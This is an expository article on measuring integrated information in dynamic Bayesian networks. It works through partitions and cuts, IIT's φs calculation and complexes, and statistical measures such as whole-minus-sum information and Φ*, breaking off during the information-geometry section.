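# Integrated information in dynamic Bayesian networks: how the choice of partition and state space decides what counts as one system

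## What it means to measure integration by cutting a network

Integrated information is the information that a system of interacting units carries as a whole, beyond what its parts carry separately. To measure it, researchers describe how the system changes from one moment to the next, remove the influences between some of its parts, and calculate how much information about the system's states is lost. If no information is lost, the parts were independent and the "system" was only a collection. A large loss is evidence that the parts work as one, although researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

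The measure is best known from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. IIT identifies consciousness with integrated information, but the measure can also be used without any view about consciousness, for example to compare the complexity of networks. No formula for it is generally accepted. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight units and found no two that agreed consistently. The candidates share the procedure of dividing and comparing, which a network of two units is enough to illustrate.

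### The network and its transition probabilities

The usual starting point is a dynamic Bayesian network. An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it (its parents). The dynamic version adds time by repeating the same variables at every time step, with each step forming one "slice" of the diagram. *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Sanghai, Domingos and Weld, 2011) credits this version to a 1989 paper by Dean and Kanazawa.

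Two assumptions keep the diagram small. The next state depends only on the present state and not on earlier ones, and the rules stay the same at every step. Two slices, now and next, then describe the whole process, because any longer history is the same pair of slices over and over. Ouyang, Chen and Tang (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Large-Scale Dynamic Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, write the step from one slice to the next as a product with one factor per unit:

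P(next state | present state) = P(next state of unit 1 | its parents) × … × P(next state of unit n | its parents)

*What caused what?* (2017) describes a small system of one OR gate and one AND gate. The OR gate is on at the next step if at least one of the two gates is on now, and the AND gate is on if both are. With the OR gate written first, 10 means that OR is on and AND is off. The states 00, 10 and 11 each lead back to themselves, and 01 leads to 10. Because the gates never fail, every transition probability is 0 or 1. These probabilities form a table with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. A system of n binary units has 2ⁿ states, so the table is 4 by 4 for two units and 8 by 8 for three.

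Now suppose each gate gives the right output only nine times in ten. A system in state 10 stays there if both gates work, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It moves to 11 if the OR gate works and the AND gate fails, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the gates fail independently or, more generally, that the units are independent of one another given the previous state.

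Dynamic Bayesian networks, as Sanghai and colleagues define them, may also have arrows within a single time slice. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 statement of the theory by Larissa Albantakis and colleagues, adds the assumption that there are no such arrows. This excludes, for example, a pair of units that both take their value from the same coin toss. Each unit is on half the time, so the product rule gives probability 1/4 to each of the four joint states, whereas the shared toss gives 1/2 to 00 and 1/2 to 11. The restriction is useful for measuring integration because a cut acts on arrows that run from one step to the next, and would leave a dependence within a step intact. IIT's models then fit the older framework, and Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, treats them as dynamic Bayesian networks.

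### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) gives the standard examples of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die, which has log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. A loaded die has less entropy because its outcome is easier to guess.

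Mutual information measures how much two variables have to do with each other:

I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

where H(A,B) is the entropy of the two taken together. If A is a fair coin and B always shows the same face, the pair has only two possible outcomes, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two coins that land separately it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far one distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

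D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The divergence of p from q is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes the result. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, illustrate it with three AND gates, each of which fires if the other two have just fired. If the current state is unknown, all eight previous states are equally likely. If the current state is 001, the previous state must have been 110, and the divergence of this new distribution from the uniform one is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the current state is 000, four previous states remain possible and the divergence is 1 bit.

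Mutual information is the divergence between the actual joint distribution of A and B and the one they would have if they were independent, so it compares a whole with a version of itself split into separate parts. Measures of integration extend that comparison to a network that changes over time.

### Partitions and cuts

A partition divides a system's units into groups that do not overlap and that together include every unit. Three units have five groupings:

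- {1} {2} {3}
- {1,2} {3}
- {1,3} {2}
- {1} {2,3}
- {1,2,3}

The last grouping leaves the system whole, so there are four ways to cut it. (Balduzzi and Tononi did admit the undivided grouping in 2008, as a special case; later versions of IIT dropped it.)

A partition divides the units into groups, and a cut removes the influences between those groups. The standard way to cut a connection, according to *PyPhi* (2017), which describes a software toolbox for IIT, is to make the source look like random noise to the target while the source's other connections still transmit its true state. Suppose unit 1 feeds both unit 2 and unit 3, and the partition is {1,2} {3}. After the cut, unit 3 receives a random state in place of unit 1's state, while unit 2 still receives the true state. A cut can also act in only one direction. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a 2026 refinement of IIT, considers partitions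 in which a part has its inputs, its outputs or both cut.

The simplest formula for the loss compares the information the whole carries with the sum of what the parts carry. Let X be the state at the first step and Y the state at the second, and let Xᵢ and Yᵢ be the states of part i at those steps. Then

loss = I(X;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ)

Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, derives this expression by averaging the 2008 measure over all the states a system can enter, assuming that every state at the first step is equally likely. Under that assumption, the loss can also be found by comparing two probability distributions over first states for each second state. One uses the whole second state as evidence. The other is computed part by part, using each part's second state as evidence only about that part's own past. The loss is the divergence of the whole-system distribution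 from the part-by-part one, averaged over second states.

### Two units that swap, and two that keep

Two binary units form a swap pair if each takes on the other's previous state, and a keep pair if each holds its own state. Griffith calls these pairs GET-GET and KEEP-KEEP.

| Present state | Next state, swap pair | Next state, keep pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 |
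| 11 | 11 | 11 |

If each pair starts in all four states equally often, the present state has an entropy of 2 bits. In both pairs, each present state determines a different next state, so the next state also has an entropy of 2 bits. The present and next states together have only four possible combinations, each with probability 1/4, so their joint entropy is also 2 bits. The mutual information is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits for both the swap pair and the keep pair.

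The next step is to separate the two units. In the swap pair, the first unit's next state comes from the second unit, so its own present state doesn't help predict it. The four combinations of its present and next state are equally likely, and its mutual information with its own future is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The same holds for the second unit. The loss is therefore 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits, which is all the information the whole pair carried. In the keep pair, each unit's present state fixes its own next state, so each unit carries 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and the loss is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

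The divergence gives the same result for a single state. If the swap pair is now in 10, it must have been in 01 one step ago. Considered separately, each unit could equally have been on or off, so all four previous states are equally likely. The divergence is log₂ (1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. If the keep pair is now in 10, its previous state must have been 10 whether the units are considered together or separately, so the divergence is zero.

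Noise lowers these figures without changing the pattern. If each unit copies its source correctly three times in four, each pair carries about 0.38 bits from one step to the next. Cutting the swap pair still destroys all of this information, while cutting the keep pair destroys none.

The keep pair is a small version of an example Tononi used in 2004, the sensor chip of a one-megapixel digital camera. The chip's million two-state photodiodes can together take 2 to the power 1,000,000 states, which is a great deal of information. But no photodiode affects any other, so cutting the chip into individual diodes would not change how the camera works. Epasto and Nardelli (2010), in *On a model for integrated information*, proved for the 2008 model that if a system consists of two parts with no influence between them, the cut between those parts loses no information, whatever the system's state.

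There is less agreement about the swap pair, because even in this simplest example the answer depends on what one means by integration. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, calculated the backward-looking part of successive IIT measures for both pairs. The keep pair scores 0 every time. The swap pair scores 2 on the 2008, 2014 and 2023 versions but 0 on the 2025 version, which gives 0 to every system without noise. Griffith thinks 0 is the right value for a different reason, which is that two streams of information cross in the swap pair but never meet.

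### Observing a system and intervening on it

A table of transition probabilities can be read as observational or interventional. On the observational reading, an entry records how often one state follows another while the system runs undisturbed. On the interventional reading, it gives the probability of the next state after someone sets the present one. The two can differ if, for example, an outside signal reaches unit A at one step and unit B at the next. A's state then predicts B's next state, but setting A by hand has no effect on B. A network drawn from the observations would therefore contain an arrow from A to B, even though A does not influence B.

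IIT takes the interventional reading. Albantakis and colleagues use the notation do(u), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, for setting the system to state u. They assume a description of the system complete enough for the two readings to coincide. In 2004, Tononi likewise counted all the effects one part could have on another, "not just those that are observed" when nobody disturbs the system.

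An accurate record may also be too limited to reveal the wiring. If the swap pair and the keep pair both start in 11, they stay there forever, so their records are identical. Setting the first unit to 0 distinguishes them on the next step, because the swap pair moves from 01 to 10 while the keep pair stays in 01.

Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, made this point with noisy networks of three units, each of which copies one unit correctly with probability 0.75. In one network the units copy one another in a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all three units are on, every unit is copying a unit that is on, so both networks give the same probability to every next state. Yet the ring has a system integrated information (φs, the quantity IIT uses to decide whether a set of units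 is one system) of about 0.49 ibits (IIT's unit for information about one selected state), while the other network, taken as a whole, has zero. The two networks match only in their predictions from that state. They behave differently from 110 (the first two units on, the third off), and because noise eventually takes them through every state, an observer could tell them apart from a long enough record.

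The choice of reading also affects how much weight each starting state receives. Someone who intervenes can set every state equally often, but an observer has to use the frequencies that occur. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) stress in their summary, *Integrated information theory*, that IIT gives all states equal weight beforehand. Its proponents argue that what a system is should not depend on the frequencies an outside observer records. For example, a swap pair that stays in state 11 has no uncertainty under its observed distribution, so it carries no information and loses none when cut. With equal weights, cutting the same pair loses 2 bits.

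Other researchers have allowed different weightings of the starting states. Epasto and Nardelli rewrote the 2008 model to accept any starting distribution, including the one a system settles into over time. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), a study of simulated creatures, compares a measure that allows other starting distributions with one that imposes equal weights. The two measures agree when the starting states are equally likely but generally differ otherwise. Equal weighting is also awkward because it includes states that a system can never enter by itself. A pair made of an AND gate and a unit that is always off never produces 01 or 11, but both states count as much as the others in calculating its integration. In 2014 Griffith listed the choice of starting distribution among the things that still needed stronger justification.

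### From one cut to many

Barrett and colleagues trace IIT back to the dynamic core hypothesis, which Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. According to this hypothesis, every conscious experience is both unified and one of a vast number of possible experiences, and brain activity should show both properties at once. The hypothesis did not include sufficient conditions for consciousness.

Tononi's 2004 paper made that further claim and supplied a procedure. To test a division into parts A and B, one replaces A with independent noise sources, measures the mutual information between that noise and B's response, repeats the test from B to A, and adds the two results. This gives 2 bits for the swap pair, 1 in each direction, and zero for the keep pair, matching the figures above by a different method. Earlier calculations had treated neural activity as a stationary process and so ignored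 changes over time. Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 paper extended the measure to discrete networks that move from state to state, with a separate value for each state a network enters.

Two units allow only one cut, so the examples so far have left no choice. Three units do. If Tanabe's two networks run without noise, each carries 3 bits from one step to the next, and the loss formula gives these results:

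| Cut | Ring of three | Swap pair (1 and 2) and a keeper (3) |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} {3} | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| {1,3} {2} | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| {1} {2,3} | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| {1} {2} {3} | 3 bits | 2 bits |

The ring loses at least 2 bits however it is divided. The second network also loses at least 2 bits under three of its four cuts, but it loses nothing under the cut that follows the real gap between the pair and the third unit. Balduzzi and Tononi describe a similar case with four units that form two separate swap pairs. The whole carries 4 bits. Cutting between the pairs loses none, splitting off a single unit loses 2, and a cut into two parts that separates every unit from its partner loses all 4.

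Whether a network appears to be one system can depend on where it is cut. If two pairs of nodes are unconnected to each other, a cut that splits the pairs instead of separating them can make all four nodes look like a single, strongly integrated system. In 2004, Tononi proposed looking for the "weakest link", the division with the smallest loss after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. This adjustment requires a judgement about how to compare unequal cuts, and some later measures make it differently or not at all.

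## The view of integrated information theory: a system is one if every cut weakens its power over itself

IIT bases its choice of which cut counts on its account of consciousness. The theory lists the properties that its proponents believe every experience must have, and requires matching properties of the units that support an experience. The resulting measure, φs, differs from the simpler loss formula in three ways: it is calculated for the current state rather than averaged over states, it covers both the causes and the effects of that state, and it allows one-way cuts. IIT then counts a set of units as one system only if the set also has a higher φs than every set that overlaps it.

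### The postulates and the two principles

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* illustrates the properties of experience with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists only for that person, and it is this particular experience. Its left half does not appear separately from its right half. It has definite borders, since it includes the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind their head.

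To put these properties in physical terms, IIT equates existing with having cause–effect power, which means that something can change the thing and that the thing can change something. Four of the theory's postulates then decide which units form a system:

- Intrinsicality: the units must have cause–effect power over one another, and not only over things outside.
- Information: the current state must single out one previous state as its cause and one next state as its effect.
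- Integration: the units must do this as a whole, so that every way of dividing them costs something.
- Exclusion: the system must consist of one definite set of units.

A fifth postulate, composition, concerns the structure inside a system and plays no part in φs.

The postulates leave open how to choose when several candidates qualify, and IIT adds two principles for this. The principle of maximal existence selects the strongest of the candidates competing for one place: "what exists is what exists the most". The principle of minimal existence rates a candidate that must meet several conditions at once by the condition it meets least well: "nothing exists more than the least it exists". IIT's proponents defend both as good explanations and do not derive them from the postulates. The focus on the weakest cut depends on the second principle, because someone could agree that a system must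 be irreducible and still prefer to rate it by its average cut.

### Finding the cause and effect of the current state

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full calculation, which can be followed by hand for a noisy swap pair. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2's state correctly nine times in ten, unit 2 copies unit 1's state correctly three times in four, and the pair is now in state 10.

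The calculation first deals with the units outside the candidate system, called the background. The pair has none, but most candidates do. Marshall and colleagues hold every background unit fixed in its current state. The final version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, published eight months later, keeps this rule for effects but changes it for causes, because the background may have been in a different state one step ago, when it acted on the system. The newer rule averages over the earlier states the background could have been in, giving more weight to those that make the current state likelier. The difference can be small. In a three-unit example, the score of one unit taken alone fell from 0.06 in the preprint to 0.04 in the published paper, and the ranking of the candidate sets stayed the same.

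IIT next sets a baseline for chance by giving every starting state equal weight, as it usually does. All four next states of the swap pair are then equally likely, so the chance of each is 1/4.

Each possible effect e and each possible cause c of the current state s then receives a score, which IIT calls intrinsic information:

effect: ii(s, e) = P(e | s) × log₂ [P(e | s) / P(e)]

cause: ii(s, c) = P(c | s) × log₂ [P(s | c) / P(s)]

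P(e) and P(s) are the chance levels. P(c | s) is the probability that c came before s, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that all previous states were equally likely. The logarithm measures how much one state raises the probability of another above chance. The factor in front, the selectivity, measures how concentrated the probability is on a single state.

The swap pair goes from 10 to 01 if both copies succeed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The score for 01 is 0.675 × log₂ (0.675 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.97 ibits. The other three next states are less likely than chance, so their scores are negative. By the principle of maximal existence, 01 is therefore the effect. The cause is also 01, with the same score.

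The selectivity factor makes this quantity behave differently from mutual information. A unit whose next state is certain, but would otherwise be on half the time, has 1 ibit. Adding a second unit that behaves at random leaves the mutual information at 1 bit but halves the intrinsic information to 0.5 ibits, and a third random unit halves it again. Marshall and colleagues give an example with four units. When the network has no noise and every next state has a different previous state, it has 4 ibits on both the cause side and the effect side. If one unit then goes to the wrong state four times in ten, both values fall to 1.95 ibits, whereas the mutual information would fall only to about 3.03 bits. If that unit instead duplicates another unit's rule, two previous states lead to the current one, and the cause side drops to 1.5 ibits and the effect side to 3.

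### Cutting in one direction

Intrinsic information measures how much power a set of units has over itself, but two unconnected halves could each contribute part of it. IIT therefore tests for integration using directional partitions, which cut each part's inputs, outputs or both. It replaces each cut connection with noise by averaging the receiving unit's probabilities over all possible states of the disconnected units, weighted equally. Multiplying the units' new probabilities together gives the behaviour of the divided system.

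In the preprint of the same paper, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain why the cuts must have a direction. They consider a part that receives connections from the rest of the system but sends none back. In a two-unit version, A keeps its own state and B copies A, both without error, and both units are on. Cutting the connections in both directions leaves B's next state to chance. The loss is 1 ibit on the effect side and half an ibit on the cause side, so the pair would appear to be integrated. But B does not affect the next state of either unit. A cut that removes only B's outputs shows this, because B has no outputs and the loss is zero.

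More generally, φs is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* applies this to three circuits that count to eight, each made of three units that never fail. All three circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs and step through an equivalent cycle of eight states. Two have a φs of 2 ibits. The third has a φs of zero because one of its units sends input to the other two but receives none from them.

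With the cause c* and effect e* already chosen, the losses under a partition θ are

φe(θ) = P(e* | s) × log₂ [P(e* | s) / Pθ(e* | s)]

φc(θ) = P(c* | s) × log₂ [P(s | c*) / Pθ(s | c*)]

where Pθ is the probability after the cut. If a cut happens to make the state more likely, the loss counts as zero. A system must both have a cause within itself and produce an effect within itself, so by the principle of minimal existence its loss under θ is the smaller of the two:

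φs(θ) = min {φc(θ), φe(θ)}

The swap pair has two connections, so there are three different cuts. Its cause and effect sides give the same values, so one column covers both.

| Cut | Probability of 01 after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Connections the cut could remove | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to unit 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.395 | 1 | 0.395 |
| Input to unit 1 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.572 | 1 | 0.572 |
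| Both inputs | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.967 | 2 | 0.484 |

The minimum information partition (MIP) is the one with the smallest value in the last column. Dividing the loss by the number of possible connections, which Marshall and colleagues prove is the largest loss a partition can cause, keeps a cut from scoring higher just because it is large. This division is used only to find the MIP. φs is the undivided loss for that partition, so the swap pair has a φs of 0.395 ibits. This is less than half of the pair's intrinsic information because the less reliable connection, the one into unit 2, limits the pair's integration.

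### The order of the choices

The whole procedure alternates between taking the largest and taking the smallest:

| Step | What one chooses | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cause state and an effect state for a candidate set | Largest intrinsic information | Maximal existence |
| 2 | The cause side or the effect side, for each partition | Smaller loss | Minimal existence |
| 3 | A partition | Smallest loss per possible connection | Minimal existence |
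| 4 | A set of units | Largest φs | Maximal existence |

Step 1 chooses the cause and effect states using the uncut system, so that every partition is measured by how much less likely it makes the same cause and effect. If one chose the states again after each cut, the measure could count the divided system's power to bring about something else. Steps 2 and 3 have to come before step 4 because step 4 compares sets of units by their values at their own weakest cuts. A set with a great deal of intrinsic information but one weak connection therefore scores lower than a smaller set without such a weakness.

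If two partitions tie in step 3 because they have the same loss per possible connection, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* takes the one with the larger total loss. Such ties are common in symmetric networks, and the rule can double the result.

### Three networks of four units

Marshall and colleagues tested the measure on three networks that differ only in how strongly their units influence one another. Each unit adds up its inputs, counting a unit that is on as +1 and one that is off as −1. Each input has a weight, and the weights into any unit sum to 1. The unit then comes on with probability

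P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × weighted sum))

where a larger k means less noise. With k = 3 and every unit off, each unit stays off with probability 0.95, and all four stay off together with probability 0.82.

In the first network, the units form a loop with strong connections in one direction (weight 0.4) and slightly weaker ones in the other (0.3), so no unit is more separate than the others. In the second, A, B and C have strong mutual connections (0.3), while D mostly follows its own state (0.4) and has weaker connections with the rest (0.2). The third consists of two pairs, with weights of 0.4 inside each pair and 0.15 between them.

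| Network | Minimum partition | φs (ibits) | Share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Two neighbours from the other two, in both directions | 0.339 | 48.1% |
| Three and one | D's connections to A, B and C | 0.063 | 10.0% |
| Two pairs | One pair from the other, in both directions | 0.148 | 21.2% |

Dividing each φs by its percentage gives intrinsic information of roughly 0.71, 0.63 and 0.70 ibits. The three networks have nearly the same power over themselves as wholes, but they differ in the share of it they lose at the weakest cut, which IIT calls a fault line.

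In the second network, D and the other three units influence each other, so the direction of a cut matters. Removing D's outputs to the others reduces the network's power over itself by 0.063 ibits. Removing D's inputs from them reduces it by about 0.11, although both cuts sever three connections of equal weight. Those inputs make up 60% of what drives D, while D's outputs make up only 20% of what drives each of the others. A cut in both directions would reduce it by about 0.17. D thus counts as weakly attached because it has little influence on the rest, even though the rest has a fair amount of influence on D.

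In the other two networks, the result depends on the rule for breaking ties. A one-way cut between the same two pairs loses exactly half as much as the two-way cut and could remove half as many connections, so the two cuts tie. Taking the larger loss gives 0.339 and 0.148, while taking the smaller would give about 0.170 and 0.074. The ranking of the three networks would not change, but the size of φs in symmetric cases depends partly on a convention.

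### Searching for complexes

A network usually contains many overlapping sets with a φs above zero. In IIT, a set is a complex if its φs is higher than that of every other set that shares a unit with it, and only complexes count as systems. To find them, one computes φs for every possible set, accepts the set with the highest value, and discards every set that overlaps it. One then repeats the selection among the remaining sets until none are left. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest value, neither counts, and the search continues without them.

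Marshall and colleagues ran this search on a network of eight units, A to H. Strong connections (0.45) link units A through E in a one-way loop, and weaker ones also run among them. F depends mainly on its own previous state (0.769). G and H are strongly connected to each other (0.769) but are far noisier, since k is 0.2 for them and 2 for the other units. All connections between these three groups are weak (0.033).

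Eight units form 255 possible sets. The set {F} has the highest φs, 0.49, and accepting it as a system removes the 128 sets that contain F. Of the remaining 127, the five-unit loop {A,B,C,D,E} has the highest value, 0.12. Removing every set that overlaps the loop leaves only {G}, {H} and {G,H}, of which {G,H} has the highest value, 0.06. The network therefore divides into {F}, {A,B,C,D,E} and {G,H}.

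A single unit, F, comes first, which may seem odd in a theory about integration. With every unit off, F stays off with probability 0.88. If F had been on, it would have gone off with a probability of only about 0.25. Its present state therefore makes a large difference to its next one, worth 0.56 ibits on the effect side and 0.49 on the cause side. A partition needs at least two parts, so F cannot be divided, and all of its intrinsic information counts as integrated. The five-unit loop can be divided, so its integrated information is limited by its weakest cut. F rules out larger systems that include it, but not the loop, which does not overlap with it.

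The loop shows how a set can become a system all at once. Starting with A and adding B, C, D and E in turn raises intrinsic information at each step. But φs stays low for the first four sets, because the loop is open and some one-way cut can avoid all its strong connections. Adding E closes the loop, so every cut has to break a strong connection, and φs jumps. Adding F, G or H to the five creates a new weak place to cut, and φs falls again.

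Exclusion can also rule out a set that is well integrated by any ordinary standard. In one of the networks in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, all six units together have a φs of 0.15, but four of them have 0.27 on their own. Under IIT, the four are therefore a system and the six are not, which critics of the theory dispute. The paper acknowledges that an outside observer would see the six units behave as a highly integrated whole. It suggests that the human brain may be similar, with a densely connected region towards the back forming the main complex and the remaining regions breaking up into many small complexes.

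### The 2026 refinement: a system must leave itself alternatives

All the values so far come from the 2023 formula, which gives the highest scores to networks without noise. William Mayner, William Marshall and Tononi argue in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that this was a mistake by IIT's own standards. They consider a single unit that always keeps its state and is now on. An experimenter can switch it off, see that it stays off, and conclude that its state makes a difference. Left to itself, though, the unit is always on, so it has no alternative states and cannot make a difference to itself.

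Their new formula measures the alternatives by what they call intrinsic differentiation:

differentiation = −log₂ P(e* | s)

with the corresponding expression, −log₂ P(c* | s), on the cause side. It is zero if the effect is certain, and it grows as the effect becomes less certain. The old intrinsic information keeps its formula and takes the name intrinsic specification. Intrinsic information, ii, is now the smallest of the four values, differentiation and specification on each of the two sides, and it sets a ceiling on φs:

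φs = min {φc, φe, ii}

φs is zero for a system without noise, however its units are connected, because the system has no differentiation. It is also zero for a completely random system, which has no specification. For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, φs is the smaller of p log₂ (2p) and −log₂ p, and it peaks at 0.427 ibits when p is 0.744. At p = 0.9, the old formula gives 0.76 ibits and the new one gives 0.15.

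The argument fits the postulate of intrinsicality, but the formula applies it to only half of the measure. The other half, specification, still depends on an outside experimenter, because it compares the effect with a chance level that comes from setting the system to every possible state.

Applying the ceiling to the 2023 examples changes some of them considerably:

| Example | φs, 2023 formula | φs with the 2026 ceiling |
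|---|---|---|
| Four units, loop | 0.339 | 0.280 |
| Four units, three and one | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Four units, two pairs | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Eight units, F alone | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Ring of six units, each copying the last with 98% reliability | 1.74 | 0.16 |
| The two integrated counting circuits | 2 | 0 |

The ceiling lowers scores only where a set is both well integrated and reliable. The noisy swap pair still scores 0.395 ibits because its differentiation is higher, at 0.567. The eight-unit network still divides into the same three complexes, with F first.

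In other networks, the ceiling changes which units belong together. For example, two units, both off, follow the same kind of rule as those above, with k = 4. Each gives its own state a weight of 0.6 and the other's a weight of 0.4. Under the 2023 formula, each unit alone scores 0.46 and the pair scores 0.32, so each unit is its own system. But each unit stays off with probability 0.98, so its differentiation is only 0.026 ibits. The pair stays off with probability 0.96, so its differentiation is 0.052 ibits. Under the new formula, these ceilings become the scores, so the pair scores higher than either unit and the two form one system.

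This is because differentiation on the effect side adds up over units, since the probability of the joint effect is the product of one factor per unit. In a reliable network, where differentiation is scarce, a larger set can therefore score higher than the smaller sets inside it. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* considers idealised systems of different sizes that stay in their current state with probability p and otherwise move to any other state with equal probability. (Units that are independent given the previous state could not spread their errors so evenly.) The best balance between differentiation and specification is at p = 0.744 for one unit and at about 0.34 for six units, where intrinsic information reaches about 1.5 ibits. Large systems can therefore score well if one next state is much more likely than any other, even if it is far from certain.

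The result was milder in a more realistic network. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise in a six-unit network from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* and searched it for complexes. All six units form one complex when k is above roughly 0.775, and below that the network breaks up into pairs. The new ceiling affects φs only when k is above about 2.84, so it does not cause the break-up. Because of the ceiling, φs is now highest at an intermediate noise level instead of continuing to rise as the noise falls. The original example had k = 4, so its six units remain a single system, but the ceiling gives them a lower φs than the 2023 formula did.

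## The statistical view: integration as the distance from a model with the connections removed

Calculating φs requires the complete table of transition probabilities, including the rows for states the system may never enter. A neuroscientist with an hour of brain recordings does not have this table and can rarely fill it in by setting neurons to chosen states. Other researchers therefore treat integration as a property of the statistics a system produces while it runs, and choose between measures by their mathematical behaviour and how they perform on data.

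### Whole-minus-sum information

Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, gave up equal weights for two technical reasons. First, a voltage can take any value on an unlimited range, and probability cannot be spread evenly over such a range. Second, the next state of a real system often depends on several earlier states, and equal weights at one moment do not specify the earlier ones. They kept the simple loss formula, I(X;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ), but took the probabilities from the frequencies in the recording. The result, whole-minus-sum information, keeps each part's influence on its own future and leaves out everything that passes between parts. If the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, one can calculate every term from the covariances between the recorded signals. For other data, Barrett and Seth offered a variant that uses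 the errors of linear predictions and gives the same result in the Gaussian case.

Replacing equal weights with observed ones changes the number from a measure of a system's capacity, or what its mechanism could do, to a measure of a process, or what the system does. Barrett and Seth point out that William James thought of consciousness as a process.

However, the formula can give a negative value. Suppose two units are always equal and each keeps its state, with both on in half of all runs and both off in the rest. The pair has only two states, so it carries 1 bit from one step to the next. But each unit also carries 1 bit by itself, so the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. If their starting states were independent, the same two units would be the keep pair, whose loss is 0. The result here is negative because both units carry the same bit and the formula subtracts it twice.

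Negative values also occur in units that influence each other. In *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015), Oizumi, Amari and colleagues simulated two such units. Each unit's next value was 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise. Whole-minus-sum information fell below zero once the correlation between the two noise inputs passed about 0.2. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading the measure as a balance instead of an amount. A positive value then shows that the whole predicts its future better than the parts do, but a negative value doesn't rule out integration, because shared information may be masking it.

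Oizumi and colleagues proposed that any measure of integration must never be negative and never exceed I(X;Y), the information that the whole system carries. Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 measure meets both requirements because equal weights make the units independent at the first step. The requirements are harder to meet with observed frequencies.

### Stochastic interaction and the second receiver

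Stochastic interaction, which Nihat Ay introduced in 2001, counts uncertainty gained instead of information lost:

stochastic interaction = Σ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the next state given the present one. The measure deletes the arrows between parts and any remaining dependence between the parts' next states. It keeps each part's arrows to its own future and all correlations in the present state. For two parts, it equals whole-minus-sum information plus I(Y₁;Y₂), the information the parts share at the second step. Adding this term corrects for the bit that whole-minus-sum subtracts twice, so the pair of equal units scores −1 + 1 = 0.

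Stochastic interaction is never negative, but it can be too large. Suppose a coin is tossed at every step and two units both show the result. No information passes from one step to the next, so I(X;Y) is 0. Yet each unit has 1 bit of uncertainty and the pair together also has 1 bit, so the stochastic interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, calls it debatable whether this should count as integration. No information flows between the units, but the same information flows into both.

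Oizumi and colleagues avoided both problems with a measure called Φ* (phi-star). They imagine a receiver who sees the system's present state and tries to work out the previous one. A receiver who uses the true transition probabilities obtains I(X;Y) bits. A second receiver uses a simplified model q, in which each part follows only its own past:

q(y|x) = p(y₁|x₁) × p(y₂|x₂)

Φ* is the information that the second receiver misses:

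Φ* = I(X;Y) − I*(X;Y)

I* = max over β of { −Σ p(y) log₂ Σ p(x) q(y|x)^β + Σ p(x,y) log₂ q(y|x)^β }

The network keeps all its arrows, and only the receiver's model lacks the ones between parts. That model still uses the true distribution of earlier states, p(x), so it reflects, for example, that two units always start out equal.

The exponent β corrects for double counting. Suppose the two equal units now flip together one time in ten. If the second receiver sees both units on, it would treat them as two independent pieces of evidence that both were on before, although they are only one. Setting β to 1/2 takes the square root of 0.9 × 0.9, which gives the correct weight of 0.9. The second receiver then loses no information, so Φ* is 0, whereas whole-minus-sum information is −0.53 bits.

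### Projecting onto the closest disconnected model

*A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015) puts several of these measures into one geometric framework. Each possible joint distribution of X and Y is a point in a space, and the distributions that satisfy the conditions for a disconnected network form a surface in it. To measure integration, one projects the actual distribution p onto this surface by finding the point q on it with the smallest divergence D(p‖q). That divergence is the loss.

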